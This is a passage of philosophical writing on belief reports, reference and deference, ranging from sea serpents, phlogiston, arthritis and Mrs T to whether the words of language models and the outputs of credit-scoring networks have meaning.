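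Smith is not sure he hears the difference. He also objects that "things Horatio doesn't believe in", unlike "whale", does not name a kind of thing. Szabó needs the distinction to work for kinds because he wants to apply it to numbers. We may learn nothing about sentences that mention whales from an oddity in a sentence that mentions Horatio's beliefs twice.

Wimmer, in *Belief-in is belief-that with affectivity and evidentiality*, finds another weakness in the example. People who say "I don't believe it will rain" usually mean that they believe it won't, and "Horatio doesn't believe in ghosts" usually suggests that he thinks there are none. On this reading, both of Szabó's sentences describe Horatio as unreasonable, because he would think that certain things exist while also thinking that they don't. If the phrase means only that he has no belief in the things, both sentences describe him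 as modest. Wimmer admits that if both sentences have both readings, it is unclear why only one of them sounds wrong.

Smith thinks that, for kinds, someone believes in Fs if and only if they believe that there are Fs. He tests this on the curator. "He believes in sea serpents" misleads in the same way as "He believes that there are sea serpents", and adding "but not as such" corrects both. Szabó has therefore conflated two distinctions, one between "in" and "that" and one between accepting something fully and accepting it with reservations. Szabó says that he is using "believing in" as a term of art, and Smith does not object to that. But if we reserve the phrase for people who accept the whole stereotype, it follows from our definition that those who believe that there are Fs but reject part of the stereotype don't believe in them, and we learn nothing about numbers from it.

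An older theory supports Smith here. *Belief-that and Belief-in*, by Kriegel, reconstructs Franz Brentano's view that every judgement accepts or rejects an object. Someone who judges that all dogs are cute, for example, rejects a dog that is not cute. So, like Szabó, Brentano held that what we believe in is not a proposition. Yet he would have considered "Jimmy believes that Santa Claus exists" a cumbersome way of saying that Jimmy believes in Santa Claus. Szabó's claim about plural terms is therefore not enough to separate believing in something from believing that it exists. Only his separate requirement that the stereotype be true does that.

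### Sets, monsters and hot coffee

Wimmer thinks that "believes in" differs from "believes that", though not for Szabó's reason. The philosopher H. H. Price had earlier distinguished two senses of "believes in". In the factual sense, Carol believes in sets if she thinks that sets exist. In the evaluative sense, Daniele believes in public transport if he thinks that it is efficient and that this is good. Wimmer doubts that there are two senses. "They aren't children any more, but they're still my children" makes sense because "children" has two meanings, whereas "Carol doesn't believe in sets any more, but still believes in them" sounds contradictory.

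He proposes a single meaning that depends on the conversation:

"S believes in O" is true only if, for some property F at issue in the conversation, S believes that O has F.

Carol believes that sets exist, if the question is what exists, or that they could serve as the foundation of mathematics, if the question is what could. Wimmer adds two conditions that speakers normally take for granted, one of which is that the believer has some feeling at stake. Fara supports Borussia Dortmund and expects Bayern to beat them, but she does not believe in Bayern, because a Bayern win would give her no satisfaction. Six-year-old Gino does believe in the monsters in his wardrobe. He thinks having them there is bad, but proving his parents wrong would give him some satisfaction.

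The other condition, according to Wimmer, is that a believer must either be unable to check easily or have a reason to make up their mind before checking. It would be odd to say "I believe in the coffee" to mean that it is hot, because anyone can taste it and find out. The remark makes sense if a friend has made the coffee and wants reassurance that it is good, which gives the speaker a reason to take a view before tasting it.

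This account fits the curator well. He cannot easily check what lives in the deep sea, and he would be pleased to find that he was right. It is true to say that he believes in sea serpents when people are discussing whether there is anything behind the sailors' stories, but it is natural to say that he does not when they are discussing whether any snake grows that large. Smith needs "but not as such" because he wants one short answer for both conversations.

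Wimmer's account does not support Szabó's middle position on numbers, however. It implies that someone who thinks numbers exist, and cares about being right on that question, believes in numbers even if they think the stereotype is false. Wimmer's later paper, *Believe is not a propositional attitude verb*, comes closer to Szabó on the grammar. He argues that "believe" means the same before "in" and "that" and does not express a relation to a proposition in either case. But he still explains the difference between the two kinds of report by what the believer would feel, without appealing to the stereotype.

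### How wrong is too wrong?

Smith's phrase does not work for everything. A psychiatrist may think that some people once called witches had schizophrenia, but we would not say that she believes in witches, though not as such. Nor would we say that a modern chemist believes in phlogiston, though not as such. Smith thinks these stereotypes are too wrong for the phrase to apply. The men in Szabó's example reject less of the stereotype, because they still expect a living creature that is big, sinuous and not bulky like a whale.

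Kitcher, in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), explains what phlogiston was supposed to be. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn because they are rich in phlogiston, which they give off into the air. Wood that has lost its phlogiston is ash. A metal that has lost it is a powdery "calx", which we now call an oxide. A flame in a closed jar goes out because the air can take up only so much phlogiston. Modern chemists describe the same processes very differently:

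| Process | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a metal in air | The metal gives phlogiston to the air and becomes a calx | The metal takes oxygen from the air and becomes an oxide |
| Heating the red calx of mercury | The calx takes phlogiston from the air and becomes mercury, leaving "dephlogisticated air" | The oxide breaks up into mercury and oxygen |
| Pouring acid on a metal | A salt and "inflammable air" | A salt and hydrogen |

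No single substance escapes from everything that burns, so nothing quite fits what these chemists meant by "phlogiston". Smith thinks the same would be true of numbers if the nominalists were right. Either our ordinary conception of numbers is in order and we can say without reservation that there are numbers, or there is nothing even of the right general sort, and adding "but not as such" would not let us say that there are.

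This argument depends on how large the mistake about numbers would be, and Smith acknowledges that he has no account of how wrong a stereotype may be before the phrase stops working. Someone could reply that almost everything we say about numbers would still be true, including that 7 is prime and that 2 comes between 1 and 3, and that we would have to give up only the philosophers' claim that numbers exist outside space and time. But those statements can be true only if there is something they are true of. The curator can say roughly what he thinks sea serpents are. A person who says that there are numbers, but not as such, should likewise be able to say what they are instead, and Szabó does not do so in the passages Smith discusses.

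### The nearest thing to phlogiston

David Lewis offered something closer to a measure in two papers, from 1970 and 1972, on the meaning of scientific terms. He compared a scientist who introduces new terms to a detective who announces that three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to commit a murder, and who identifies them only by telling the story of what they did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then they are X, Y and Z. If the detective has made one small mistake, about when Y went up to the attic, then strictly speaking the story is true of nobody, but we would still say that it is about them. Lewis concluded that new terms stand for whatever comes nearest to making the story true, as long as it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He admitted that this kind of nearness is hard to analyse.

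The simplest way to measure how well something fits a stereotype would be to count the claims it satisfies. Suppose the stereotype of a sea serpent is that it lives in the sea, is enormous and is a snake. The curator's unknown mammal satisfies the first two claims, but so does a blue whale, and an ordinary sea snake satisfies the first and third. If two out of three were near enough, we would already know that sea serpents exist.

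We can do better by adding claims and giving each of them a weight. Let the score of a candidate x be

score(x) = the sum of the weights of the claims that are true of x

and let us give 2 points for living in the sea, 3 for being enormous, 2 for being long and sinuous, 2 for being a snake and 1 for being unknown to zoology. Then the candidates score as follows out of 10:

- the curator's mammal: 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8
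- an Indian Ocean sea snake: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6
- a blue whale: 2 + 3 = 5

If 7 points is near enough, the curator believes that there are sea serpents, but not as such, and someone who believes only in whales does not believe that there are sea serpents. This agrees with Smith, but the weights and the pass mark were chosen to agree with him, and other choices give different answers.

Phlogiston shows how much depends on the weights. The best modern candidate for phlogiston may be the electron. A metal gives up electrons when it becomes an oxide and regains them when it turns back into metal. Electrons also make metals shiny, as many phlogiston theorists thought phlogiston did.

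| Claim about phlogiston | True of electrons? | Weight if burning matters most | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning things give it off into the air | No | 5 | 2 |
| Air can take up only so much of it | No | 2 | 2 |
| A metal loses it on becoming a calx | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| A calx that regains it becomes metal | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| It makes metals shiny | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Score for electrons | | 3 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |

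With equal weights and a pass mark of 6, modern chemists would believe in phlogiston after all, though they wouldn't think of it as phlogiston. Few people would accept that. A natural reply is that the weights shouldn't be equal, because phlogiston was above all the stuff that burning things give off. Jackman weighs beliefs by which of them a person would give up first, and this supports the reply. But a chemist who cared mainly about metals might have given up different beliefs first, and then it would be unclear whose weights we should use.

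There may be no right answer to whether a particular assumption belongs to the definition of a term. Papineau (1996) discusses this question using the example of "belief" itself. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if our minds contain no states with the internal causal structure we ordinarily take beliefs to have, then there are no beliefs. A year later Stich thought there was no fact of the matter, since it is unclear what "belief" refers to. Papineau agrees that the question has no determinate answer, though for somewhat different reasons. If he is right, we can expect some reports of belief to be neither clearly true nor clearly false, however much we know about the believer and the world. Lewis's proposal still explains why sea serpents and witches are easy cases. The curator's animal fits the stereotype of a sea serpent well on almost any reasonable weighting.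 No woman ever made a pact with the devil or cast a spell that worked, and without such claims little of the stereotype of a witch is left.

### Priestley's mice

Kitcher instead asked what particular statements by phlogiston theorists were about. The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had claimed that we cannot express theories like this one in modern terms. The phlogiston theory seems at first to support their claim. "Dephlogisticated air" meant air with the phlogiston removed. Since phlogiston does not exist, there is no such air, and the phrase seems to refer to nothing.

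Priestley put mice in dephlogisticated air and found that they did well. He then breathed some himself and thought his chest felt "peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards". It is hard to deny that he was breathing oxygen and describing what it was like. Henry Cavendish exploded the same gas with inflammable air and obtained water, and his report makes good sense if we read it as being about oxygen and hydrogen.

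Kitcher proposes that we stop looking for a single translation of the phrase. He compares the phrase to a name in an invented story. Eustacia Evergreen, a famous millionairess, is tired of publicity and hires an impostor to lead her public life. The impostor moves to a new town and makes friends with her neighbours. When George tells Alice that Eustacia has invited them to go skiing, he is talking about the impostor, who issued the invitation. When another neighbour promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, he is talking about the millionairess, and he cannot keep his promise. The neighbours do not know that they are using the name for two people.

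We work out whom a neighbour means by looking for the event that best explains why he said what he did, and the same method works for Priestley. When he reasoned that any gas left after heating the red calx of mercury must be "dephlogisticated air", he relied on the old definition of phlogiston as the substance that burning things give off, so the phrase referred to nothing. When he described what happened to mice in a jar of oxygen, he was reporting what he had seen, and the phrase referred to oxygen. Kitcher uses Grandy's principle of humanity to choose between such explanations.

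He calls the set of events that can fix a word's reference in this way its reference potential. "Dephlogisticated air" came to have a mixed reference potential because Priestley and his colleagues assumed that the gas from the red calx was air without phlogiston. Anyone who knows of this assumption can follow what they wrote without sharing it. Priestley had stated it openly, so Antoine Lavoisier, who rejected phlogiston, could understand him fairly easily and say where they disagreed.

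Other parts of the theory can be rescued in the same way. Phlogiston theorists ranked metals by how easily they burn and said that one was "richer in phlogiston" than another. Kitcher takes this to describe a real relation, which we would call a greater affinity for oxygen. Even the word "phlogiston" sometimes referred to something real. For a time, Priestley and Richard Kirwan thought that phlogiston was inflammable air, so when they described its properties during that period, they were describing hydrogen.

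*Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* reports that late eighteenth-century researchers sometimes used names from rival theories interchangeably for the same gas, which is evidence that chemists treated the names much as Kitcher suggests. "Dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into other names for oxygen, although opponents of phlogiston had no equivalent for "dephlogisticated". The whole phrase could label a gas in a jar, much as "sea serpent" labelled an animal for the men of solid reputation. A modern chemist could therefore say that there is dephlogisticated air, but not as such, and still deny that there is phlogiston in any sense.

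We can say that Priestley believed of oxygen that mice thrive in it, just as Nora's father says what she believes of Number 42. But we should not say Priestley believed that the air around us contains oxygen, because that would suggest he thought of the gas as we do. The best word for reporting his belief in phlogiston is "phlogiston" itself. Because the theory is false, a modern substitute for the word is harder to find, but we can still learn the word and use it.

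Kitcher's method is hard to apply when a single remark draws on both events. Suppose Priestley had said that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air because such air has plenty of room for phlogiston. He would have been describing a gas he had handled and also drawing on the old definition, and he would have seen no difference between the two. It is unclear whether anything about Priestley settles which event fixed what he meant. Kitcher replies in effect that George cannot tell two Eustacias apart either, and that when we can't decide, we can list the candidates and consider what the remark would mean on each. That is often good enough for someone reporting the belief. "He thought the gas from the red calx had room for phlogiston" conveys what Priestley believed without deciding which event fixed his meaning.

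The method also cannot replace Lewis's. Villagers who accused a neighbour of witchcraft were talking about a real woman, and when they said "The witch has gone to market," they could have been reporting something they had just seen. We can truthfully say that they believed of her that she had gone to market. It does not follow that witches exist and the villagers merely had a mistaken stereotype of them. A link to something real shows what a particular remark is about, but whether there are any Fs also depends on how much of the stereotype is true.

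### Atoms that can be split

John Dalton was badly wrong about atoms, but we have no trouble reporting his beliefs about them. In 1808 he held that each element consists of atoms that nobody can divide, create or destroy, and that all atoms of one element have the same weight. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Physicists later found electrons inside atoms, found that atoms of one element can differ in weight, and learned to split them. We still say that Dalton believed in atoms, and that he believed water contains atoms of hydrogen and oxygen. It would be strange to say that he was thinking about something else, or about nothing.

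A weighted score helps to explain why. Chemical reactions do not split the nuclei of atoms, so Dalton's claim was close to the truth for the phenomena he studied. He was also right that different elements have different kinds of atoms, and that these combine in fixed proportions to form compounds. Kitcher's method leads to the same conclusion. Dalton never handled a single atom as Priestley handled a jar of oxygen, but atoms caused the proportions by weight that he was trying to explain. He could not have relied on experts for a better understanding of atoms, because nobody had one yet.

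Because we can still say that Dalton had beliefs about atoms, we can also state his mistakes precisely. He thought that a particle of water has one hydrogen atom and one oxygen atom, but it has two hydrogen atoms. This led him to put the weight of an oxygen atom at about 7 times that of a hydrogen atom, when it is about 16 times. Someone who knows this can predict the weights he would assign to other compounds of oxygen. We could not explain his calculations nearly as well if we refused to say that they were about atoms.

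Chemists could have dropped the word "atom" when they learned that atoms have parts, and they could perhaps have kept "phlogiston" for whatever metals lose when they form oxides. Dalton's mistake seems smaller to us than Priestley's, perhaps partly because we still use Dalton's word. But that can hardly be the only reason, since Priestley was wrong about whether burning things give something off or take something in, which was the main thing he wanted phlogiston to explain.

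Nobody could have used Lewis's measure to settle the matter at the time, because to score a candidate we must know which claims are true of it. A chemist in 1775 who believed in phlogiston would have given it a perfect score. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* points out that even Kitcher grants that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's at first fitted the evidence about equally well. In his view, the phlogiston theorists ran into trouble in the 1780s over new evidence, especially about what substances weigh before and after burning.

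## Arthritis in the thigh: words borrowed from a community that knows more

Dalton could not ask anyone who knew more about atoms than he did, but someone with a mistaken idea of a disease can usually ask a doctor. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. Then he develops a problem in his thigh and tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

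It seems natural to say that the patient believed he had arthritis in his thigh. This description uses "arthritis" in the doctor's sense and attributes to the patient a belief he could have corrected by checking any dictionary.

### The same patient in another community

In the second step, Burge keeps everything about the patient the same and changes the people around him. The patient has the same body and diseases, hears the same words, feels the same pains and says the same things, silently to himself and aloud to his doctor. But in this community, doctors and dictionary writers apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints.

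The third step is to ask what this second patient believes. Burge thinks the patient does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. His community's word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, he has no other word for it, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. If we call the wider group of ailments "tharthritis", then the second patient believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and he may well be right.

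So two people can be alike inside and still believe different things, because their communities use a word differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism. If it is correct, Lewis's interpreter cannot work out all of Karl's beliefs from the physical facts about Karl alone, because she also has to know how other people talk. The patient doesn't acquire the concept of arthritis from the doctor's correction either, since, as Burge notes, the patient could have dropped dead as soon as he mentioned his fear, before the doctor could correct him.

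### Elms and steamships

Putnam had already made a similar point about words. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech and thought of each as a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" still applied to elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. He imagined an exact double of himself on a planet where people use the two words the other way round. The double's word "elm" applies to beeches, though nothing in the double's head differs from what is in Putnam's.

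Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can test whether a ring is really gold. All of them need the word "gold", but only the testers need to know how to recognise the metal. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. Using a word with the meaning fixed by people who know more is called deference.

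Deference lets people share our concept even if their conception of it is poor. Putnam knew too little about elms to distinguish them from beeches, while the patient knew a lot about arthritis but was mistaken about part of it. We can truthfully report that Putnam believed there was an elm in the garden, which is different from believing there was a beech. But the report would not help us predict which tree he would point to.

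### Drinking orangutans

Burge thought that a speaker can use a word without having the concept it expresses. Suppose an otherwise competent speaker thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, and says he has had orangutan for breakfast every day this week. It would be misleading to report that he thinks he has been drinking apes. He believes he has been drinking a fruit drink, but is wrong about its name. The patient at least knows that arthritis is a painful disease, whereas this speaker does not even know that orangutans are animals. It is hard to say how much someone must know before deferring to other speakers can give them the concept. Andrés Balsera argues, however, that we can sometimes describe a person's attitudes with a general term even if the person lacks the concept it expresses.

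One objection to Burge is that we should reinterpret the patient too. Perhaps he is like the friend who calls a ketch a yawl, and by "arthritis" he means tharthritis. Then his belief about his thigh may be true. Davidson was sympathetic to this view and, according to Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation*, criticised Burge for claiming that social usage can determine the contents of a person's thoughts.

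The patient's reaction to the doctor counts against this reinterpretation. If he had meant tharthritis, learning that arthritis affects only joints would have given him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. He thinks he was wrong, though he could have said, as the New York jurors might have said about fish, that he was using the word more broadly. The reinterpretation would also affect his other beliefs. When he and the doctor agreed that he had arthritis in his wrists, they would have been talking about different things.

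Jackman thinks we can reconcile Davidson's approach with the social character of language, and his test of which belief a person would give up first suggests how. The patient would sooner give up his belief about his thigh than his assumption that he and his doctor mean the same thing by "arthritis". So even an interpreter who cares only about what the patient himself means has a reason to consult the doctor. A more stubborn patient, who replied "Well, that's what I call arthritis", would be a good candidate for reinterpretation.

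Other philosophers accept that the community fixes what the patient's word refers to, but add a second kind of content that he shares with his counterpart. Both men complain of pain in the thigh and expect the same sort of treatment, and the difference between arthritis and tharthritis doesn't help explain why. To predict which ailments either man will call "arthritis", we need to know how he himself sorts them.

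### Luke, the ants and the language model

A language model trained only on text has processed far more writing about elms than most people ever read, but it has never had contact with a tree. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether such a model's words can still refer to things in the world. They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants wandering through sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of those words. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends the sentence in a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

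All Luke knows about Peano comes from one sentence, which makes the same mistake. He knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel. But his use of the name goes back to Peano, so it refers to Peano, as in Kripke's example about Gödel.

A common argument against language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, whose arrangement cannot show what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke had only a string of symbols too. The strings in a model's training data have a history of use, and that history can determine what they refer to even if the reader doesn't know it. They conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, which they do not claim to settle. Membership may require drawing suitable inferences, such as "This is a tree" from "This is an elm", but models are best at learning connections between words. It may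 also require an intention to use words as the community does. In a child, such an intention can only be implicit, and they leave open whether a model could have one.

The last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to chat, and eventually writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most of us would say that he is talking about Peano. The example is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things without ever perceiving them. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because Izzy is a human who writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out.

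### A new name for Robespierre

A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no intentions, and even if the wind blew the original into the machine. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words could inherit their meaning in a similar way. For a whole sentence to be meaningful, they require more than meaningful words. If a program picked single words at random from its data and happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would not count the sentence as meaningful. A modern model produces text that people can understand because it learned from such text, and it would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. They think this dependence allows even its new sentences to inherit meaning.

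Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so there was no earlier use to borrow from. On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone.

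Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention came from the people who rated the model's answers in training, its creators, the user or the reader, and find problems with each option. For example, if a random process generated the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They point out that interpretationists have a simpler solution. If intentions explain the model's behaviour well enough, the model has those intentions and can introduce names as people do. They treat the invented names as some evidence for this view.

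The evidence is fairly weak, because we could also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. The description around the name consists of existing words and is enough to make a reader think of Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response, though it means rejecting the natural impression that the name itself refers to him.

### Does borrowing take an intention?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that deference itself requires an intention. They cite Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. To borrow a name, we have to intend to use it as the people we heard it from did.

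Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to talk like everyone else would not be enough. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so the meaning of "bat" here depends on what she had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing in a language model could play this part. The model converts text into numbered tokens, and "bat" receives the same vector, or list of numbers, in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to do that.

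The point about vectors describes only the first step of the computation. Later layers combine the vector for "bat" with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between the two sentences. Researchers can test whether this difference affects what the model writes next. An effect would not prove that the model has intentions, but it would remove one reason for denying that anything inside it distinguishes the two meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that we could interpret a set of vectors in endlessly many ways, but the same seems true of the activity of Sita's neurons.

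They also argue against Lederman and Mahowald by imagining a language whose sentences look just like English ones but have wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on English. They take this as a sign that models respond only to statistical patterns that correlate with intelligibility. But Burge's patient would also have said the same words in the other community, and Burge concluded that the words would have meant something else there, not that they would have meant nothing. If Burge is right, the example gives no reason to deny that a model can borrow meaning.

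Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that we can learn from what models write. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, we take it to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. They say we are pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. A reader who wants to know about bats will interpret the answer the same way whether or not this is a pretence, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know what the model believes. If a model's sentences mean nothing, we cannot learn what it believes from them in the way we can from a speaker's sentences.

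### What makes 550 mean "high risk"?

A chatbot writes in a human language, but SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), produces only a number between 1 and 1,000. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down because SmartCredit has given her 550, a very poor credit score. Cappelen and Dever simplify this to the statement that Lucie is high risk and ask what makes the output mean that.

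For some programs, the code shows why the output means what it does. If a program tries to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor and then prints that 5009 is prime, its steps show why the output is about being prime. SmartCredit, by contrast, uses ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections to turn about 100,000 numbers about Lucie into one, and nothing in that calculation is obviously about risk.

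Cappelen and Dever think this is the wrong place to look. A banknote's value depends on what people do with it, so nobody could explain that value by examining the note's threads. Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's account of names, in which someone first attaches a name to a thing and others pass it on, each intending to use it as before. SmartCredit has no such intentions, but its training may play a similar part. Its programmers labelled many old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the network until its outputs closely matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process ties the output to the property of being high risk.

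Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. It is then unclear whether SmartCredit learned from cases of being high risk, or from cases of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. We could go by what Pat intended, but a theory might instead go by what the labelled cases really have in common.

It may also matter how the training measures error. Let p be the probability that SmartCredit gives to "high risk" for someone who really is high risk. Two common penalties for this case are:

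- Brier score: (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))²
- Log-loss: −log₁₀ p

| p | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.960 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996 | 3 |

The second, more confident mistake has a Brier score less than 2% higher than the first, but a log-loss 50% higher. Training with log-loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid very confident mistakes. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes such mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. They suppose that its output would mean "high risk" under a theory of content based on the Brier score, but "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" under one based on log-loss. We then need a way to choose between the theories.

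Here they adapt Williamson's principle of maximising knowledge. They choose the theory that gives the most knowledge to us, the interpreters, rather than to the system, because we interpret machines in order to learn things ourselves. The output could mean "high risk" or, more widely, "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". If there are many bitcoin speculators, the output will often be wrong on the narrower meaning, and we may learn more by giving it the wider one. If there are few, we learn more from the narrower one. How we use the output also matters. We have good reason to refuse Lucie a loan if we know she is high risk, but not if we know only that she is either high risk or a bitcoin speculator.

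This principle implies that the meaning of SmartCredit's output could change when the bank changes its lending policy, even if every weight in the network stays the same. The bank still can't choose whatever meaning it likes, because we can't know something that is false. Burge's patient also depends on other people for what he means, but those people know more about arthritis than he does. The bank may know no more than SmartCredit about who will repay a loan. Lucie might also want to learn something different from the output, and it is unclear why the bank's interests should count for more than hers.

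Lederman and Mahowald object that, under the principle, too many things count as meaningful. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". We could use the croak to predict the weather, but we would not say that the frog had used a word. Cappelen and Dever could reply that SmartCredit, unlike the frog, was trained on labels that people had given a meaning. But then the meaning of SmartCredit's outputs would depend partly on those labels, and our gain in knowledge would not be enough by itself to give them meaning.

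### What the label leaves out

Even if this account is right about the output, it does not explain how SmartCredit reached it. Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network that has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that shows about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and cannot tell her whether the trouble was her low income, some late credit card payments in her early twenties or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. Cappelen and Dever leave the content of internal states for later work. They think it is a mistake to look for the output's meaning in the computation, whether we expect to find familiar content there or content that no human could express.

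Cappelen and Dever also describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better than doctors at recognising cancer, settle on a different group of conditions that makes more medical sense, or drift until it tracks some uninteresting feature of blood chemistry. Its outputs would still carry the label "cancer". They think the question of whether such outputs are still about cancer may have no answer until people have settled how to treat the outputs. A doctor using the detector would need to know much sooner which patients it was picking out.

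One sentence can correct a patient who misuses "arthritis". Training also corrects SmartCredit, but only on the cases in the training data. Suppose the bank trains two networks on the same labelled cases. One learns to rely on whether people have paid their bills, the other on whom they follow online, and both give the same output for every past customer. On Cappelen and Dever's account, both networks' outputs could mean "high risk". But the networks might give different outputs for a new applicant who has paid every bill on time and follows many fans of French film, and the bank could not tell which network would turn her down just by knowing what "high risk" refers to.

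## Mrs T and the dog under the tree: believers who lack the connected beliefs

Burge's patient was wrong about one feature of arthritis, but he knew that it was a painful disease and that stiff joints were a symptom. Stephen Stich describes a woman, Mrs T, who lost nearly all knowledge of this kind. She worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and in her sixties she often described it and explained how it had changed the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail. She forgot how long a president's term lasts, then what a president does and who George Washington was.

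In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of a 1983 book, Stich reconstructs a conversation with Mrs T from some weeks before her death. She could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, whether assassinated people die, or whether McKinley was alive or dead. When asked whether she herself had died, she said she couldn't remember what dying was.

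Nearly everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. He uses this verdict against theories that identify a belief only by what it would cause in combination with other possible states of mind. If beliefs were sentences on a small screen in the head, the disease would have wiped Mrs T's screen almost clean but left "McKinley was assassinated". Stich supposes that her reasoning was intact. If someone restored the missing sentences, the remaining one would combine with them just as it used to, so its causal powers have not changed. These theories therefore imply that she still had the belief.

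He also gives a more ordinary example. His eight-year-old son and a physicist could both say that E = mc², but we are inclined to deny that they believed the same thing. The boy would come to share the physicist's belief mainly by learning more physics. Nobody could say exactly how much he would need to learn, or at what point in her illness Mrs T lost her belief.

### Similar enough for the purpose

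In the book's next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich concludes that a belief report compares the believer with the person making the report. His analysis comes to roughly this:

"S believes that p" means that S is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead me to say "p".

The reporter briefly acts the part of someone who sincerely says "p", and claims that the believer is in a similar state. Stich thinks we compare states mainly in three respects:

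- Causal pattern: what gives rise to the state, how it combines with other states in reasoning, and what it leads the believer to do.
- Surrounding beliefs: how far the believer's related opinions match ours. Stich calls this ideological similarity.
- Reference: whether the believer's words stand for the same things as ours, which may depend on the history of the words or on how the believer's community uses them.

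How much each respect matters depends on why we are comparing. Stich (1983) points out that the Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba in a conversation about climate, but more like Cuba in one about political systems. He can likewise reverse our verdict on Mrs T by changing the story. Suppose she sees her husband screaming in a chair and believes that he is receiving electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that the red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button will stop them if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. It is now very hard not to say that she did so because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. We want to explain her choice, so her reasoning matters much more than her ignorance of what assassination is.

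The boy's case works similarly. Suppose the producers of a quiz show want a question that little Alice will get wrong. One of them can truthfully warn the others that she knows that E = mc². But if they need someone to solve a physics problem, saying so would be misleading.

This helps with a difficulty for holists, who say that sameness of belief is a matter of degree but have trouble explaining which differences matter. Stich can answer that it depends on what we want the report for. Reports can still be precise on this view. A gallery visitor may call two portraits similar because both show men in hats, but an expert who calls a forgery similar to the original is applying a very strict standard. We also apply a strict standard to belief reports when we care about the exact words a person would accept.

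In *Reply to Egan*, Stich accepts that belief reports, as he had analysed them, are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. We judge similarity by comparison with ourselves, so a being with concepts like Mrs T's might find her easier to describe than we do. In 1983 Stich concluded that the everyday notion of belief has no place in a mature science of the mind. That conclusion seems too quick if scientists can say which kind of similarity they are measuring, but a belief report that doesn't specify the kind could easily mislead them.

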